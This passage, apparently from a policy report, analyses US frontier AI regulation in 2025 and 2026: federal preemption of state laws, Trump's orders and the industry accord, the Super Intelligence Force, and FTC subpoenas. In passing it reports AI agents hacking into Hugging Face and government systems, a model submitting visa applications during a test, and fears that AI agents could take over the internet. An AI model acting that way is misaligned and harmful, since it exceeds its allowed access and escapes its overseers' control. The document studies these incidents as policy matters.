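Supporters put the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill to avoid the Senate's sixty-vote threshold. To satisfy the Senate's rules for such bills, senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that wanted the money would have had to refrain from regulating AI. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, and negotiators tried to save the proposal by shortening it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

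The 99–1 vote against the moratorium makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority once he had clearly lost. Several of his colleagues wanted one national rule and still do. But the vote showed that senators would not override state laws without getting something in return, and supporters of preemption have since had to say what would replace those laws.

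### The December 2025 executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. It also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with such laws. The White House said it would not target laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud.

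An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. To defeat SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an act of Congress. Congress has not passed an act on the safety of frontier models. The government could argue that California is unconstitutionally regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument much harder in 2023. It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

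The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). It is right about presidents. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress, which has not given any agency that authority over the safety of AI models.

The order has achieved little. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, ABC News reported, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent". In July, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the administration published a proposal against state AI laws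 that focused on Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

In August, the Justice Department filed a statement in court supporting xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing appears to conflict with the White House's promise to spare laws that protect consumers and children. The case does not concern catastrophic risk, so even a victory for xAI might not threaten SB 53.

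The order showed Congress what the President wanted. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that again asked Congress for preemption, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Schatz and his fellow Democrat Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office. As the next majority whip, Schatz will count votes for any later compromise.

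### From a three-year ban to bills that spare stronger state laws

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 was the first serious offer to give something in return for overriding state law. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, and their rules on how people use AI once it is on the market. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the new federal duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and preempt others, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The state laws would stop applying either way, and Roll Call noted that the draft itself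 did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft, which drew "withering criticism" from important figures in both parties within ten days of its release, according to ABC News. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". That was an exaggeration, since industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner.

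The sponsors narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks. Under their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, so the ban appears to cover laws that states have already passed, despite the word "new". The summary does not mention an expiry date, so this ban, though narrower than the one in June, may last longer.

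The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, praised the "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill. It also signed the September letter asking Congress to let states go further, so it presumably tolerated the FRONTIER Act's preemption rather than welcomed it.

The September Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but the text had not been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that on 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development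 immediately. State officials who defend their own laws may therefore still want a strong federal one.

As of early December, none of the three main frontier bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It is certainly a shift in what Democrats will propose after winning an election, but it is less clear that Republicans have moved, because only one of them backs any of the bills.

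### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for preemption is that companies cannot cope with fifty sets of rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that consistent standards would help innovation and reduce fragmentation. This argument is strong for AI laws in general, since states are regulating everything from hiring software to chatbots, but much weaker for the frontier laws, because the three states have deliberately copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they have created a national standard in practice. A company that reports every incident within 24 hours would meet all three states' deadlines.

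A better argument is that the federal government is more competent to oversee AI. Bullock supports state safety laws but thinks only the federal government could run a serious system of oversight, because it has far more money and expertise and is responsible for national security. It can also show cleared staff the secret information they may need to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for the documents companies publish, which would have addressed frameworks as thin as xAI's.

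Supporters of preemption also make a democratic argument. If California sets the rule for every frontier model, Texans must live with it even though they cannot vote for California's legislators, whereas members of Congress answer to voters in every state. Supporters add that states would keep useful powers under most of these proposals. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports, for example, that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The Obernolte–Trahan bills would leave such laws alone. But such lawsuits usually follow harm, so they are a poor substitute for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

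### The case for letting states go further

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but states have, and the federal bills depend on their work. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, Obernolte and Trahan would have had much less state law to draw on.

Timing is another strong objection. Commenting on a different federal proposal, annotators at the Institute for Security and Technology warned that preemption could take effect long before the federal rules meant to replace state law, leaving a gap in which neither works. The June draft would have had this problem. Suppose Congress had passed it on 1 June 2027:

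- 1 June 2027: the ban on state laws begins.
- 1 January 2028: the Illinois audits would have begun, but the ban stops them.
- 1 June 2028: the largest developers must have hired a federally licensed verifier.
- 1 June 2030: the ban ends.

The country would have had no compulsory outside audits for the first five months of 2028, and longer if the government was slow to license verifiers. Federal verification would have operated for at most two of the three years in which federal law overrode state law.

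Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. Bullock replies that states would probably pass their most important laws in those years, as the danger becomes harder to deny. If Samuel Marks is right that a catastrophe could come within a few years, a three-year ban could cover most of the time left to prevent one. If Congress failed to agree on anything better, the modest rules of 2026 would remain the national limit for as long as the ban lasted.

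Having several enforcers is also safer than having one, because a President who dislikes regulation can tell the federal attorney general not to enforce the law. The original FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. But the text published by Lori Trahan's office would freeze a state's case over its verification rules whenever the federal attorney general sued the same company over the same violation. An administration friendly to the company could use that to take a case away from a tough state and settle it cheaply.

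The states have the better argument as long as the federal proposal is weaker or slower than the laws they already have. A federal law with the power to stop a dangerous model would be worth much more than three state disclosure laws, and Democrats would be making a mistake if they rejected it to save SB 53. Bullock proposes "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on frontier audits, disclosure and incident reports only when it replaces them with equivalent federal rules. He expects most AI safety groups would then support the June draft or stop opposing it. The July bill came close to this, but it would still stop states from strengthening their rules on those subjects.

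### How the wording would decide one state law's fate

Suppose Illinois passes another law in 2028 that requires developers to test whether a new frontier model gives useful help with biological weapons before anyone uses it, including their own staff. If it does, the developer must retrain it.

If federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed, the Illinois law stays in force and an AI company must obey both. The company would be unlikely to train a separate model for Illinois, so people in all fifty states would get the extra protection and share the extra cost.

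The June draft would override the Illinois law. It defined "development" to include training a model, changing its weights, and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds, which is almost exactly what Illinois would be regulating. Nothing in the draft would clearly replace the Illinois rule, because a federally licensed verifier could criticise the model but might have no power to make the company retrain it.

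Illinois could try to get round this by rewriting the law to ban selling access in Illinois to a model that gives such help. On its face, that regulates deployment, which the draft left to the states. But Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered another California law about pigs, which banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. A federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the court ruled that the sales ban worked as such a rule. California won the 2023 pork case, which involved no federal clause of this kind.

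Whether the Illinois sales ban survived would then depend on how the company could comply. If it could add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the law would affect how it offers the model and might survive. If it had to retrain the model, a court would probably treat the law as a rule about development and strike it down. The same question applies to state laws on children's chatbots, some of which companies may be able to obey only by changing how they train their models. That helps to explain why child safety groups joined a dispute about catastrophic risk.

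| Federal wording | SB 53 | Illinois test-and-retrain law | Illinois sales ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium: no state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| June 2026 draft: no state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Blocked | Blocked | Depends on whether a filter is enough |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act: no new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Blocked | Probably survives | Probably survives |
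| Federal minimum that states may exceed | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The July wording would protect the Illinois law more than its sponsors' talk of a single national standard suggests, because a duty to retrain a dangerous model is not a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report an incident, though a company would surely argue otherwise. The effect of the June wording would be even harder to predict, because no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state laws. Lawsuits over its meaning could easily have lasted longer than the three-year ban, and cautious state legislators might have waited for the result before passing anything.

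## The President's opposition and the executive branch's own measures

Whatever Congress decided about state laws, its bill would go to Donald Trump, who called the danger a hoax in September 2026. Yet his officials acted on AI safety that year, though only some of their measures had legal force. They issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline, negotiated an accord with six companies, set up a task force and investigated the industry.

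### The posts of 14 September

In the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump said only that he did not share the concern. Pressure on him grew over the weekend. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

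Trump answered on Monday with six posts on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience through Huang's phone that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

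In another post, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He evidently accepted that an AI company could do harm and that the government should sometimes stop it. But he rejected the prospect of extinction, and he wanted control to rest with the President rather than with rules Congress had written in advance.

### The race with China

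Trump's main argument is that the United States is ahead in a race with China and would lose that lead if it limited American companies. He wrote that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI.

The strongest version of this argument works even if AI is dangerous. If advanced AI determines which country has the strongest army and economy, letting an authoritarian rival build it first could itself be a disaster. And if AI might escape human control, a law stopping American companies would reduce only the risk those companies create. A Chinese company could still build the same system a little later, where American officials could not inspect it.

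One reply is that winning the race is worthless if the winner cannot control what it has built. Altman made a similar point that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump also has trouble combining the race argument with the hoax argument. He has described AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The race matters as much as he says only if AI is that powerful, and it is hard to believe that something so powerful carries no serious risk.

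Some AI laws would reduce America's lead over China more than others. Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would have given officials access to each new model for at least 45 days before release. If an American company is 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals and releases a model every four months, a 45-day review would delay each release, but the company could keep the same pace by training its next model while officials test the current one. Its lead in products on the market would shrink once, to about ten and a half months, and its lead in the laboratory need not shrink at all. A check before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce the lead more because it could delay research, and a long pause would reduce it the most. Trump's argument is therefore strong against a pause that binds only American companies but weak against testing a finished model.

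An agreement is usually the best answer to a race, and Altman said companies would need the government's help with international co-ordination. China's leaders also worry about AI. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that it endangered China's national security, though he seemed to fear foreign powers using it against China more than AI escaping everyone's control. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He has good reason to doubt that inspectors could catch every violation. But he also refuses to slow down alone, so unless he negotiates a joint slowdown he has no way to slow AI development.

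### Growth, suspicion and failed predictions

Trump also has an economic case against a slowdown. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, chip factories and power stations, and the stock market has boomed alongside that spending. Share prices slipped on 14 September when investors considered that the build-out might slow. A defender of Trump's view would say that a slowdown would certainly hurt workers and anyone with a pension financially, in order to reduce a risk that nobody can measure.

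That case is reasonable against a long pause. It is much weaker against the testing and disclosure bills, which would not stop anyone from building a data centre. The fall in share prices also shows only that investors expected slower building to reduce profits, which doesn't mean the country would be worse off. Serious accidents would be expensive too. Amodei estimated that a swarm of hacking agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or more.

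Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his AI adviser, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September backlash was a co-ordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. There is some precedent for suspecting companies that support regulation of their own industry. In 2009 the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its competitors complained that the law would protect the market leader.

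But Trump and Ted Cruz suspect the companies for opposite reasons. Cruz thinks strict rules would make them richer, whereas Trump says such rules would ruin them. If Trump is right, the companies cannot be asking for regulation in order to profit from it. A more plausible explanation, which does not require the executives to be selfless, is that a law binding every company would ease the fear of rivals that Samuel Marks and Coxon described.

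Trump's remaining argument is that people have predicted disaster before and been wrong. Predictions of doom have almost always failed, but he compared the AI warnings to those about climate change, which is a poor example because the planet has warmed much as scientists expected. A better example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Another is from February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without any disaster.

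That record is weaker evidence about extinction, though, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction that came true. Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug, so the small amount of damage that followed does not show that the bug was imaginary. Past failures are a good reason to distrust exact dates such as Coxon's "end of the decade", but not to ignore hacking that AI agents have already done.

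### The Pentagon's view

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the extinction warnings within days of Coxon's post. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he told a defence conference that they were little more than a fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He warned against a repeating "doom loop" and expected market competition, industry co-operation and open communication with the government to control the risks.

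Co-operation and communication might well help, but Coxon blamed competition for the danger, so Michael needed to explain why competition would make companies more careful. He was also not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued. Michael said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

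### How opposition slows a bill before any veto

No AI safety bill reached Trump in 2026 for him to sign or veto. A President can stop a bill much earlier by making his own party's members and leaders reluctant to vote on it.

Most Republicans in Congress hold safe seats, where the main threat is a primary challenger, and Trump's endorsement can decide a primary. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach him in January 2021, four lost their next primary and four retired. Voting to audit AI companies would offend Trump far less than voting to impeach him, and nearly all the 2026 primaries were over by mid-September. But a Republican in a close race still needed Trump's supporters to turn out in November. Conservative voters had not grown more worried about extinction, so voting for audits carried a risk and offered little gain. Thom Tillis openly rejected the word "hoax", probably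 in part because he was retiring.

Party leaders also have to consider how they spend the chamber's time. Suppose that a bill with the President's support has a 60% chance of passing both chambers and that he is almost certain to sign it. A week of Senate time then buys roughly a 60% chance of a new law. If he opposes the bill, its chance of passing might fall to 25% and his chance of signing it to 20%:

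0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

The same week now gives only a 5% chance of success. These figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a majority leader might drop a bill that could still pass. If the bill failed, the party would also have spent the weeks before an election arguing in public with its own President.

The Take It Down Act shows how White House support can help a bill. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and only two House members voted against it in April 2025. It had an easier start than any safety bill because it dealt with a crime that almost everyone condemns, but Republicans could also support it without fear of crossing the President.

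The timing of the Senate talks fits this account. Within two days of Trump's posts, senators had nearly lost hope of acting on the Thune–Klobuchar bill before the election. The posts probably contributed, but the senators were already short of time and divided over the bill's contents.

The President hardly needed to press the House, because Speaker Mike Johnson already believed that the companies could regulate themselves, and he decided which bills came to the floor. On 29 September, Johnson stood beside Trump at the White House while the President presented an agreement based on self-regulation.

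### The accord of 29 September

Six companies signed the accord: SpaceX (which owns Musk's AI business), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Two weeks after Trump called him a fake angel, Amodei came to the White House with Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

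The companies committed to put technical safety controls in place, form internal teams to monitor safety, hire independent auditors to assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended, and have a board committee review compliance. They also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".

An audit of whether a system behaves as intended could help detect loss of control, since a system that pursues its own goals is not doing what its designers meant it to. It is a much weaker check on misuse, because a model that gives a stranger detailed advice on growing a pathogen may be working as designed if its designers wanted it to answer questions. The auditors also would not decide whether a company should be building a particular system at all.

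Trump said the agreement was "almost like a constitution" and later called it "morally binding". The second description is accurate in that the accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All of the six companies except SpaceX had made similar promises to President Biden in 2023, including outside testing before release. Those promises did not satisfy Coxon, and it is hard to see why he would trust the same companies more for repeating them to a different President.

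The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce the accord indirectly. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has used that ban against companies that joined a voluntary scheme and then broke its rules. In the 2010s it brought dozens of cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow a privacy agreement between the United States and Europe. It could bring a similar case against an AI company that falsely advertised that it had complied with the accord. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers and be willing to sue a company that the President had just praised.

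Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But on the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump also signed an executive order that day, which Compton (*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026) describes as separate from the accord. It told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The order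 gives AI companies no safety duties, but it could confuse the debate in Congress, because the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence sounds like a ban on every chatbot under the government's new terminology.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It is a committee of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

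The announcement did not explain what powers the SI Force would have. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force formally adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The White House does not appear to have published the charter, and Congress has passed no law giving the force any authority. A President can set up a committee without Congress, but cannot give it the power to fine companies or ban their products. The force can use only the powers its members already have through their own agencies.

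Those powers are uneven. Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sue companies, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from them. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which do not regulate American businesses, and Kupor's office deals with federal employees. None of the four leadership posts belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports and would become the regulator under most of the bills in Congress.

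The force's leaders have still spoken like regulators. After learning that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. But the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The members instead asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It is unclear what would happen to a company that reported an incident late. California can fine a company for that, but the SI Force would have to find an agency with a suitable law.

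On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company committed itself to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December;
- hire an external auditor by 31 December;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December;
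- bring basic company standards for those controls into force by 31 January 2027;
- try to have independent members of its board meet and check its compliance by the same date.

Each company has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the companies accepted no deadline for finishing an audit. They also chose an odd order, because the auditor could start a month before the company has any minimum standards to check. The published commitments do not specify who will see the auditor's findings or what qualifies a firm to be an auditor, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a friendly consultancy.

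Still, dates make a vague promise easier to check. On 1 January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a company without one would be embarrassed. The audits may also start about a year before Illinois begins requiring audits in January 2028. However, the Illinois law has penalties, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord, which includes the deadlines, as "nonbinding".

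### Whether the government approves new models

On 4 December Hashim and colleagues wrote that Adam Schiff's licensing bill would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This implies that companies already need government approval before releasing a powerful model. However, they made the remark in parentheses and gave no example, and the main official document suggests that companies do not need such approval.

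That document is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The order's text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company may therefore decline to take part, and the order does not let officials block a release because of what they find.

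The framework also covers only part of the danger. The NSA's test measures hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall outside the framework.

The framework may be less voluntary in practice. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the developers "voluntold". Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the policy "AI Governance by Phone Call". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control directive temporarily took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. The clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the department was using a separate law. Breaking export control law can lead to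 heavy fines or prison, so Anthropic could not simply refuse.

After June, any sensible company would want to know before releasing its next model whether officials object to it. If companies routinely wait for informal approval, the government has something close to a licensing system, though without published standards, a deadline for decisions or a clear right of appeal. It is plausible that companies do this, but the public evidence does not establish it. The strongest evidence would be a finished model that a company held back because officials objected, and Hashim and colleagues do not cite one. The documents and the June directive do show that companies voluntarily give officials an early look at some models, and that the government can occasionally stop one.

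If officials already approve releases informally, a licensing law passed by Congress might add less delay than its opponents fear. It would also let companies appeal to a judge and make it harder for a later President to stop requiring approval.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC's investigation is one of the few measures that companies cannot decline. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had begun the inquiry in the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding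 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

The commission is using its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Anthropic's spokesperson has called its safeguards among the strongest in the industry, a claim that investigators can compare with internal documents. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A break-in by an AI agent might count as unfair, although the victim in the Hugging Face case was another company.

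These tests are poorly suited to extinction risk. The commission would have to show that substantial injury was likely, which is difficult when experts' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. It also cannot normally fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. Instead, it usually obtains an order, often by settlement, that can bind the company for 20 years. It can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. An order could require Anthropic or OpenAI to test its models and submit to audits, but it would apply only to that company and come after the damage was done.

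The investigation may be most useful for the documents it obtains, because the commission can compel companies to hand over the kind of internal evidence that Coxon did not publish. The commission normally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, so the public may have to wait for a settlement or a lawsuit to see it. Ferguson asks companies to co-operate voluntarily as a vice chair of the SI Force, and he can subpoena them as FTC chairman. Holding both positions makes his requests hard to refuse, but it also makes it easier for the administration to go after a company the President dislikes.

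### Which measures are binding

| Measure | Status | What it requires | What follows if a company refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models under the June order | Voluntary | Nothing; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | No penalty in the order |
| Export control directive to Anthropic, June | Binding | Anthropic had to comply | Fines or prosecution |
| Accord of 29 September | Voluntary | Controls, safety teams, auditors and board review | No penalty; perhaps an FTC case over false claims |
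| Order renaming AI | Binding on agencies only | Agencies use the new term | Does not apply to companies |
| SI Force's demand for prompt incident reports | Unclear | Early warning of breaches and hacks | No published penalty |
| SI Force's December and January deadlines | Voluntary | Hire an auditor and take four other steps | No penalty |
| Informal approval of new models | Unclear | Perhaps waiting for officials not to object | Possibly another export control directive |
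| FTC subpoenas | Binding | Documents and testimony | A court can order the company to comply |

Only two of the executive branch's measures bind companies, and neither sets a safety standard for frontier models. The export control directive dealt with one company's models, and the subpoenas require companies to answer questions. The administration has not required all frontier developers to test their models or keep them under control.

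### Why the posts and the measures differ

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord about auditing AI systems. He may not have changed his mind, since the administration had never opposed every kind of control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published with the June order, claims credit for eliminating President Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", but in the order Trump acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. He objects mainly to general rules that Congress, a regulator or a state could enforce without him. The accord, the export control directive, the SI Force and his December 2025 order against state AI laws all leave the decision with the President and his appointees. This approach is close to what he had posted about guardrails and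 a strong President.

The election probably affected the timing. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote, and most Americans wanted AI companies to do more to prevent serious harm. The accord let him respond to them without slowing the construction of data centres, which he defended at the same event. Ignoring the hacking was also harder than calling extinction a hoax, because the targets included his own government. Nextgov had reported that OpenAI's agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

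Discretion has some advantages over a statute. Officials acted against Anthropic's models within days, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still rewriting their draft. A President can also drop a measure that does not work without needing sixty votes in the Senate. But companies cannot plan around unpublished standards, and the public has no assurance that officials will treat a friendly company the same as one that is suing the Pentagon. How well such measures work also depends on how well the President judges the risk, and Trump has said that the gravest risk does not exist.

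The SI Force's 120 days will end about six weeks after Democrats take control of Congress. If its members recommend binding rules, Republicans could vote for a bill without defying Trump. If they recommend more voluntary deadlines, he could cite the accord as proof that no legislation is needed.

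## Company appeals, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went to the White House in September for the signing of the voluntary accord. On 30 November each published a proposal that would restrict their companies far more than the accord does. Industries rarely ask for limits on themselves, yet Congress had passed no such law by early December, partly because of the companies. They have not agreed on which rules they want, and the bill that Anthropic privately took to Congress was weaker than the rules Amodei's essays call for. An OpenAI executive and some of OpenAI's investors also paid for campaigns against politicians who regulate AI.

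### The employees' letter and the problem of slowing down alone

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Such tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival has slowed down.

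The letter was easy for employers to support because it would not bind any company and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman sounded slightly more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he had paused some of OpenAI's training after the break-in and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

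In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race, and each rates the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). One company's ratings might be:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

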